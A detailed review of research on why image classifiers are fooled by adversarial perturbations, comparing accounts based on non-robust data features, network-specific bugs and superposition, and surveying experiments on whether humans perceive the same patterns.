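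Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small change to a picture can contain a small amount of a robust feature. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1 towards the new label. If the new labels are random, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, which the attack moves to 1.1, and half are dogs, which it moves to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network could learn from this difference that higher values mean "cat", and it would then classify every unaltered picture correctly using a feature that people can see.

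To estimate the effect of this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that provably resist small attacks. With random relabelling, it reached 23.5% on the untouched test images. That is 13.5 points above chance, compared with 53.3 points for the full network, so leakage could explain about a quarter of the random version's success. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but the 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result. The true share could be larger, because a deep network could use visible features that a linear classifier cannot. The control with a robust network also suggests leakage, since it gave 25.2% under random relabelling even though few non-robust features were available.

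Goh's classifier reached only 6.81% with fixed relabelling, below chance. In the cat and dog example, all the pictures labelled "cat" are now dogs with a value of −0.9, so a classifier learns the wrong rule from the visible feature. Goh found no evidence of leakage here and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the concern was valid and had been one of their main reasons for making the fixed version.

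The fixed version also addresses the gap in the formal definitions. If a feature were the sum of a visible, useful quantity and a fragile, useless one, an attack would reverse only the useless part. The visible part would still be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the resulting images would fail on untouched ones. The 43.7% accuracy therefore cannot come from features of this kind alone.

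### Learning from another network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 just long enough to reach 63.1% accuracy on test images, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress, for example, was labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing and these labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

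Wallace regards these results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as cases of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what that network has learned. In a toy example supporting this objection, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, which left no regularity to discover, and a small network memorised them. A second network trained on adversarial examples for the first still classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

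In the toy example, however, the second network had to recover only what the first had memorised. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, so what the second learned from the first also had to hold for new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues argue similarly that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiments work when the two have different designs. It must be learning features, and if those features were useless on new images, it would do badly. They suggest that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

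This answers the doubt about whether the features are useful. But learning from labels that look wrong does not by itself show that people cannot see the patterns involved, since the pattern could be a green background, which everyone can see. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the conclusion that people cannot see the patterns depends on the small budget, which limited how much the picture could change.

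Wallace's reading also makes clear that the second network depended indirectly on correct labels. The first network learned from 50,000 correct labels which patterns go with categories such as "frog", and the alterations to the images passed some of that knowledge to the second.

### Medical images and the price of robustness

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random version on five sets of medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. They altered only training images that the first network had classified correctly, and changed no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-category accuracies, so a very common category could not inflate the scores as dogs could in Restricted ImageNet.

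The new networks beat chance on all five sets. On PathMNIST, which contains tissue slides, balanced accuracy was 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. On the chest X-rays, which show either pneumonia or healthy lungs, it was 81.62%, against 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features alone, but they used only random relabelling, which is open to Goh's objection about leakage. Relabelling by a fixed rule would have been more convincing. They also found that the new networks got almost nothing right under attack, but this does not rule out leakage, because standard networks, which also use visible content, do no better.

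They also tested adversarial training, which discourages models from relying on non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on the retinal scans. Across the five datasets, the loss was between 2 and 12 percentage points.

The order reversed when the test images differed from the training images. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images corrupted by noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and other distortions. The standard network scored 24.89% on the corrupted PathMNIST images, and the robust one scored 45.78%. On the corrupted retinal scans, they scored 27.72% and 60.90%. The robust network did better on every dataset except the chest X-rays, where it did not outperform the standard one. The definition of a non-robust feature did not guarantee this result, because it concerns the worst change an attacker can find,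 and these corruptions were not aimed at any network.

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those clinicians normally work with, and no clinician examined them. The corruptions were artificial, so the results may not apply to differences between hospitals' scanners. Mouton and colleagues also note that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap, and that they tested only one type of network.

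Robust models show a similar loss of accuracy on other image sets. In Bunzel's comparison of robust and standard models, the average loss on unaltered pictures ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, for models meant to resist small attacks, to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. About half of the comparisons used a standard model of a related rather than identical design. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The model that best resists attacks of up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best standard model reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures. Two robust models did better than their standard counterparts on unaltered pictures, by about 0.4 points.

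*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of this loss to the difficulty of the training, which keeps networks from learning features in some images. The paper's method starts from a standard network's weights and uses a softened form of that network's predictions as labels. Networks trained this way learned more features and lost less accuracy.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) puts more weight on the missing features. Its method keeps the attacks used in training from altering the salient parts of a picture, so the network can learn some influential non-robust features alongside the robust ones. If both accounts are partly right, non-robust features contributed less than the 12 points lost on PathMNIST.

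Some attacks within the budget also change what people see. According to work that Zimmerli and colleagues cite, larger networks and more data would raise accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 only to about 90%, partly because some of the attacked pictures fool people too. So people may be able to see a feature that such an attack reverses.

### Where the patterns might come from

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that a network may do well on standard image sets without any information that people would regard as meaningful. The fixed version supports this for CIFAR-10, since the visible content in its training images could only mislead the network. But the training and test photographs came from the same collection, so a feature that counts as useful might be a lasting property of dogs and frogs or a trace of how the pictures were gathered, shrunk and compressed.

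Ilyas and colleagues ran a partial check on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers built later. The network trained on the fixed version classified 44% of the new images correctly, about the same as before. The network trained on the random version got 55% right, down from 63.3%. The patterns are therefore not limited to one test set. However, the new images came from the same large archive of web images as the old ones, so they could carry the same traces.

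The result may also depend on the networks. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain network designs may be able to learn these features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features taken from a classifier were much less useful to networks that learn without labels.

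## Whether the patterns belong to the data or to the network

When a change too small for people to see makes a network label a photograph of a dog as a frog, the change may contain a pattern that is more common in photographs of frogs than in other photographs. In that case, the network has learned something about photographs that people miss, and other networks could learn it from the same data. But the change may instead trigger an odd response that the network acquired in training and that matches no pattern in the data. That response would be a quirk of the network and would not give it knowledge that people lack.

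The relabelling experiment is evidence that ordinary attacks use patterns in the data, but Engstrom and colleagues never meant to rule out adversarial examples that come from faults in a network.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that exploit only such faults. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and this adds a little genuine evidence of a plane. To keep such evidence out, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks with the same design and data as the target but different random starting weights. Each step of the attack then lowers the sum

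L(f, x, plane) + the average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, dog)

where L is the loss, x is the picture and f is the target network. The first term falls as the target moves towards "plane", and the second stays low only while the other ten still answer "dog". The table compares this attack with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255 for each pixel value.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
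|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled images, a new network gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After the same training, it gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The newly trained network in the second row was not one of the ten. The last two rows come from the fixed version of the relabelling experiment, in which all dogs get the label "frog". With Nakkiran's images, the new network learned to match the visible content with the wrong labels and almost never gave the true label. Two changes of the same maximum size can therefore both fool a network even though only one contains anything that helps classify new photographs.

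Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden pattern. Every image is entirely white or entirely black, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If white is 1 and black is −1, the noise moves a pixel by at most 0.1, so a rule based on average brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01 then reversed its classification of almost every test image. A network can fit the wrong labels only if its output changes sharply between nearly identical images. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

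Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define a second feature that has the same values on all natural images and differs only on altered ones. The second feature counts as useful and non-robust, so by this definition every dataset, including the black and white squares, has non-robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's examples exploit faults, but think they also support the view that attacks transfer when they alter useful features. Nakkiran's examples hardly transfer, and networks learn almost nothing from the dataset made from them, which fits the trend Engstrom and colleagues found when comparing five network designs. They argue that repairing the faults would not end the problem, because an attacker could still reverse the useful features.

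### How many attacks exploit faults

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tries to measure how often ordinary attacks exploit faults of a single network. It trains four more networks with the same design and data as the target, averages their category probabilities, and checks how far the average moves when an attack alters the picture. The score is

(distance between the four networks' average answers to the original and the altered picture) / (typical distance between their answers to natural pictures of the two categories)

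When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a frog, a score of 1 means that, for the other networks, the altered picture differs from the original as much as a real frog differs from a real dog. A score near 0 means that the change barely affected the other networks, and the paper calls such an example an adversarial bug.

The share of bugs depends strongly on the budget. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.05, for a standard ResNet-50 and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. That method looks for weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low.

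| Budget, in steps out of 255 | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The weakest attacks seem to rely largely on bugs. The share of attacks that count as bugs falls as the budget grows, but it takes a budget of 8 before nearly all successful attacks on the standard network also affect the other networks. The shares depend on the cut-off. At a budget of 1, the standard network's share is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 64.3% with 0.10. A score above 0.05 also does not mean that the other networks were fooled. In Nakkiran's test, about half of the ordinary attacks with a budget of 8 failed to produce the intended wrong answer in a new network, although hardly any attacks of that size count as bugs here.

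Sharpness-aware training gives some reason to think the two weaknesses have different causes. It removed most of the bugs, and at a budget of 1 it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that also changed the other networks' outputs stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, the same as with standard training. Adversarial training raised that minimum to about 13 steps.

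Bugs are also easier to disrupt. The paper altered attacked pictures with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, all of which had been used in training the network. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the original label.

The score has its own weakness, because the four comparison networks share the target's design, training method and data. If every ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 develops the same fault, that fault will score as a pattern in the data. The paper acknowledges that its assumption may fail for some designs, and that bugs and useful features probably lie on a continuum.

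Another of its experiments suggests that the patterns depend considerably on the network. The paper rebuilt the training images from a robust network's features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a new network on them in the standard way. With a budget of 8, the new network's accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the robust network. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the new network had apparently found non-robust features in images made from robust ones. The paper concludes that a dataset does not by itself determine which features a network learns.

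### Patterns that help only one kind of training

If the choice of features depends on training, a pattern that helps one method may be useless to another. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture, for instance with different crops and colours. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to pictures.

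Li and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a standard supervised network, one trained on labels, processed it much like a different picture. They then gave the altered picture the other picture's label. They trained a network on these pictures with each of three methods that do not use labels. Next, they fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's outputs, using the labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on natural images, and called the ratio relative usefulness.

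Across the four methods, including supervised training, the lowest relative usefulness on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for pictures rebuilt from a robust network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. (The paper's detailed results appear to give 0.074 for contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet, which would be lower still.) With supervised training, the non-robust features kept a relative usefulness of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not "real" features.

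These ratios are low but not zero. On CIFAR-10, the relative usefulness for contrastive learning was 0.433. If that method reaches about 78.5% accuracy on natural images, as it did in another of their tests, the non-robust features gave about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.134 would amount to guessing only if the method were less than 4% accurate on natural images.

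A feature could also fail this test and still be real. An altered picture still looks like a dog, with a faint trace of something else. In supervised training, the trace helps the network predict the label "frog". It barely helps a network trained to fill in hidden parts of the picture, because it makes almost no difference to the pixels that network has to predict. A visible feature could fail the test for the same reason. The hallmark on a spoon is excellent evidence that the spoon is silver, but it covers so little of a photograph that it would barely help a network fill in the rest.

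Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. But non-robust features are more like the hallmark, because they help a network classify untouched photographs, in which a backdoor mark does not appear.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by using networks trained on ordinary photographs. Attacks on a supervised ResNet-50 also fooled supervised networks of other designs but rarely fooled a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, so the training method mattered more than the design. Part of this gap comes from how the attacks work. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version, without the random alterations and extra output layers used in contrastive training, lowered it to 33.2%.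 A direct attack on classification lowered it to 0.8%.

Non-robust features from contrastive training also transfer poorly to supervised training. When Li and colleagues extracted such features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Robustness did not transfer between methods either. A contrastive network trained on images rebuilt from a robust supervised network had an accuracy of 0.23% under attack.

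Checking whether a pattern is useful across training methods is therefore a good way to test how general it is, and probably whether it has much to do with the objects in the picture. But a pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is in those photographs even if only one kind of training finds it.

### Interference between stored features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples result from how the network represents features. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across all the units, or a direction in a 20-dimensional space. This is called superposition. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so with more than 20 features, some directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that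 overlap with it.

If feature i overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, and an attacker activates feature i by a small amount δᵢ, the target's activation changes by

the sum over i of δᵢεᵢ

Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this sum stays small and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. But an attacker can activate many features together. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.05. Each adds 0.005 to the target, but together they add about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, with pixels in place of stored features.

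On this account, the static that makes the network classify a dog as a frog is a mixture of faint traces of many features. These features don't need to have anything in common except that the network stores them in directions that overlap with "frog". This would explain why the static looks like noise to people, since it would contain no hidden frog pattern.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy network that compresses a list of 100 numbers, the features, into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

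h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list, h holds the 20 units, W and b are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on inputs with different proportions of zeros. When more of the inputs are zero, features are less often active together, and the network packs more features into the same units. They then attacked each network with changes to its inputs a tenth the size of an average input. The more features a network had packed in, the more the attack damaged its reconstructions, except that the damage dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions.

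They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training on the same kinds of input made the toy networks pack in fewer features. Average interference was about twice as high in the standard networks as in the robust ones. Many robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number. The toy task has no categories, so there is no label for a hidden pattern to predict. Like Nakkiran's squares, it shows that a network can be vulnerable without having learned a non-robust feature of the data.

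The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders to compare ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features in a large learned dictionary, and it should be less accurate when the layer has more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately. Attacked pictures also activated more dictionary features than untouched ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step attack.

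Both findings also fit the view that the patterns are in the data. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so a robust network may have fewer features for the autoencoder to reconstruct. An attack that adds many weak but genuine patterns would also activate more of the dictionary.

The relabelling result is harder to explain by interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right, and that a new network can learn from these. But if the attack used features only because one network happened to store them near "frog", they would not be more common in photographs of real frogs, and learning them would not help the new network recognise frogs. Interference could explain the result only if the interfering features were also more common in photographs of frogs, which would make them predictive patterns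 in the data.

### Do networks mix their features?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) questions how much superposition real networks have. Much of the case for superposition came from individual neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and that most of the confusion came from flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

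Studies of language models give similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the one on superposition and adversarial examples. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

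Other researchers disagree, or still treat superposition as real. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, yet the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that models use superposition and study feature connections that contribute nothing to a model's behaviour or harm it.

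The new work weakens one argument for Gorton and Lewis's account, since mixed neurons are now less clear evidence that image networks pack unrelated features together. It does not refute the account, because an attack needs only many small overlaps, and a neuron with one main function could still have them. In the numerical example above, each feature adds just 0.005 to the target, which a description of the neuron's main function would leave out. The language-model studies also provide little evidence about image classifiers under attack.

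### Fine detail in ordinary photographs

Some experiments avoid the difficulty of interpreting attacks by using photographs without adversarial changes. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, from broad stripes (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes and removes the fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite.

One of the 2019 comments in *Distill* described networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures after an extreme high-pass filter. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, yet the networks classified about 50% of them correctly, choosing from 1,000 categories. No attack or earlier network had added anything to the pictures, so the patterns must have been in the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another case of networks learning from information that seems meaningless to people. But people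 can see these patterns at higher contrast, so the limit is partly sensitivity. The result also doesn't show how much of the fine detail belongs to the objects and how much comes from cameras and image files.

Standard networks are sensitive to changes at middle and high frequencies. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity but can make networks worse at handling low-frequency changes. According to the same comment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Robust networks may therefore rely on other patterns that can also fail, instead of seeing in a more human way.

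Fine detail can also mislead a network on untouched pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared standard and robust networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In six comparisons across three network designs and two kinds of adversarial training, only the robust network was right on 4.3 to 5.0% of the images. The reverse was more common. For ResNet-50, the robust network alone was right on 2,140 images and the standard network alone on 5,002.

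Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2,140 errors to "natural jammers", non-robust features that point to the wrong category. When they removed the fine detail with a low-pass filter, the standard network classified 31.8% of these images correctly. After the same filtering, it still classified 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally got right. On the images that only the standard network had got right, its accuracy fell to 23.7% under a stronger filter. Fine detail therefore seems to help the standard network on some pictures and mislead it on others, which is possible for a pattern that predicts the label on average.

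The 31.8% is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhang and colleagues selected images that the standard network had got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any disturbance could only raise it. Trimming 2% from the edges, which leaves most of the fine detail in place, moved 738 of the 2,140 images (34%) out of the group. Some left because the robust network now made a mistake, but the result suggests that many of the images were close calls. The standard ResNet-50's average confidence in its wrong answers on the group was about 52%. Any two networks also disagree on some images, so not all of the 4.3 to 5.0% can be evidence of misleading fine detail.

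In the grafting experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a misread picture with the broad shapes of a picture that both networks had classified correctly. If the fine detail were misleading by itself, the standard network should often have repeated the original mistake on the combined picture, but it did so only 0.17% of the time. When they recombined a misread picture's own fine detail and broad shapes, the network repeated the mistake 99.9% of the time, so taking the pictures apart had not caused the difference. The effect of the fine detail seems to depend on how it lines up with the rest of the picture, which anyone who examined it separately would miss.

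Which pictures are misread also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups of misread pictures as the number in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between networks of different designs was usually below 0.15, though still above the roughly 0.02 expected for two random groups each containing 4.5% of the images. After the 2% trim, 738 pictures left the misread group and 873 entered it. Small changes in framing altered which pictures the network misread but did little to reduce their number.

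### Results that divide the accounts

Several findings fit every account. Attacks transfer between networks with the same training method and data, but similar training could produce shared faults as easily as shared useful features. Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it could do so by discouraging fragile patterns, reducing interference or smoothing out faults.

It is hard to explain the fixed version of the relabelling experiment, or the networks that classify from fine detail alone, unless photographs contain predictive patterns that people normally miss. Nakkiran's squares and the toy network of Gorton and Lewis show that networks can also be vulnerable without such patterns. The accounts are therefore compatible as long as none is taken to explain every attack. The remaining dispute is about how much each cause contributes. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, faults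 specific to that network account for roughly half of the successful attacks at a budget of 1, a third at 3, a tenth at 5 and almost none at 8. No similar estimate exists for interference.

The results of Li and colleagues also show that a pattern can belong to both the data and the network. It is a fact about the photographs that a pattern predicts their labels when they are untouched, but whether a network uses that pattern depends on the network's design and training. The network may ignore many other patterns that are just as predictive.

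The two explanations differ most in their predictions about networks that keep their features separate. If interference causes most adversarial examples, such networks should be hard to fool even without adversarial training. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the data, they should be about as easy to fool as any other standard network that learns those patterns. The redesigned versions of InceptionV1 that Cammarata describes would be natural candidates for testing this.

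## Tests of whether people respond to the same patterns

Networks classify photographs partly by patterns that people seem to miss, but people may still respond to those patterns a little. Asking people whether two pictures look different is an unreliable test, because someone who is unsure about a faint difference may say the pictures look the same, while a less cautious person with equally good eyesight says they differ.

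Psychologists avoid this problem with forced choice, in which a participant has to pick one of two options even if it feels like a guess. Someone with no information will be right about half the time, so a person who is right 52% of the time over many thousands of trials must be responding to something. Luck typically moves a score by 5 percentage points over 100 trials, but by only half a point over 10,000.

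A score above chance does not show what people responded to. If one picture is blurrier, people may choose based on the blur. The result also depends on which options the experimenter offers, and much of the disagreement about these studies is about the controls and the options.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can change a decision that would otherwise be certain. The short exposure also leaves little time for later stages of the brain to send signals back to earlier ones, which probably makes human vision more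 like the networks in the study, where signals travel only forwards.

Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a first layer to the networks that blurred the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice changes of this size on the screen, but given time they could still tell what the picture showed. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which changes the picture by the same amount but removes most of the effect on networks.

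*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment again, together with newer ones. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones.

If a perturbation only makes a dog harder to recognise, people who have to answer "cat" or "dog" will say "cat" more often, so more errors do not show that they saw traces of a cat. An upright perturbation might hide the dog's face, while a flipped one would miss it. Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, so hiding important parts of the image may explain some of the original effect.

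### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a network labels adversarial images. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as something like a bagel or a robin. Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 fooling images, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone also reported that 98% of the participants did better than chance.

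In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that counting people in this way exaggerates the agreement. In one version of the test, participants could choose from all 48 labels for each of the 48 images, so someone guessing at random would match the network about once. Anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By this count, 88% of participants agreed with the network, but so would 45% of people guessing at random. None of the 335 people who took the two versions with 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

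| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: find the image that fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
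| Altered 3D object: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

All these averages are above chance, but people could often have chosen the network's label by ruling out the others. For example, one pattern that the network classified as a volcano contains a bright orange curve. Someone choosing between "volcano" and a random label may pick "volcano" only because volcanoes are orange. Dujmović and colleagues therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, all of which can show a similar orange shape. For ten images with such alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. With random alternatives for the same images, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had classified the images with more than 99% confidence, choosing from all 1,000 categories.

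The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of options. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance on the fooling images that had looked most like their labels in a preliminary study, and below chance on those that had looked least like them. Dujmović and colleagues also produced fooling images on which agreement was at chance overall.

People saw the orange curve clearly, but to them it suggested a group of possible objects, whereas the network treated it as nearly conclusive evidence for one. The results show that people and the network give different weight to the same visible feature, so they provide little evidence about patterns people cannot see.

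### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to photographs, limiting the alterations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255 and giving people as much time as they wanted. They showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for example of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. The vase is equally visible in both copies, so even a faint trace of a cat can decide the choice. With only one copy, the vase would decide the answer and the trace would have no effect.

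The bias is the percentage of choices that went to the copy the networks would favour, minus the 50% expected from guessing. If people pick that copy 55% of the time, the bias is 5 percentage points. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the average bias across the four budgets, using cats as the example category.

| The two copies | Participants | Bias | What else might explain the choice |
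|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to seem more cat-like to networks, and one altered to seem less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One copy may be sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One copy may look more distorted |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question is strange, so people may interpret it differently |

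The mirrored perturbation has the same size and statistics as the original, but it no longer lines up with the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people saw more distortion in the copies with the unmirrored perturbation, but a further control indicated that they were not choosing on that basis.

The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing of the three. People saw the same pairs of pictures in both conditions, but were asked in some blocks of trials which copy was more like a cat and in others which was more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, so this preference would produce no overall bias. The earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues similarly had people choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of neither.

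The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2 steps. At this budget, people in the test with two different target categories chose the expected copy 52% of the time. If each person's 96 trials, excluding attention checks, were spread evenly over the four budgets, the 52% comes from about 9,300 choices. Chance would typically shift a result from that many choices by about half a percentage point, so this small effect is unlikely to be an accident.

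The effect on networks was far larger. On the same kind of choice at the same budget, a network that had not been used to make the perturbations favoured the expected copy 85.3% of the time. The two results can be roughly compared using efficiency, the squared ratio of two observers' d′. With this network in place of the ideal observer, people's 52% corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.2%. Some people were surely inattentive on some trials, which pulls their score towards 50%. But even if they had guessed blindly on half of the trials, their efficiency on the other trials would be only about 0.9%, close to the 1% that Dubois and colleagues found for identifying words.

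People also made few errors when they classified single altered pictures, even at a perturbation budget of 16, and they still saw the vase as a vase rather than a cat. A network's answer to the same picture can change completely because the faint pattern affects its output more than the visible object does.

From picture to picture, the human bias correlated only weakly, at between 0.13 and 0.29, with the bias of the network that had not been used to make the perturbations. People and the network therefore respond in the same direction on average, but most of the variation between pictures remains unexplained.

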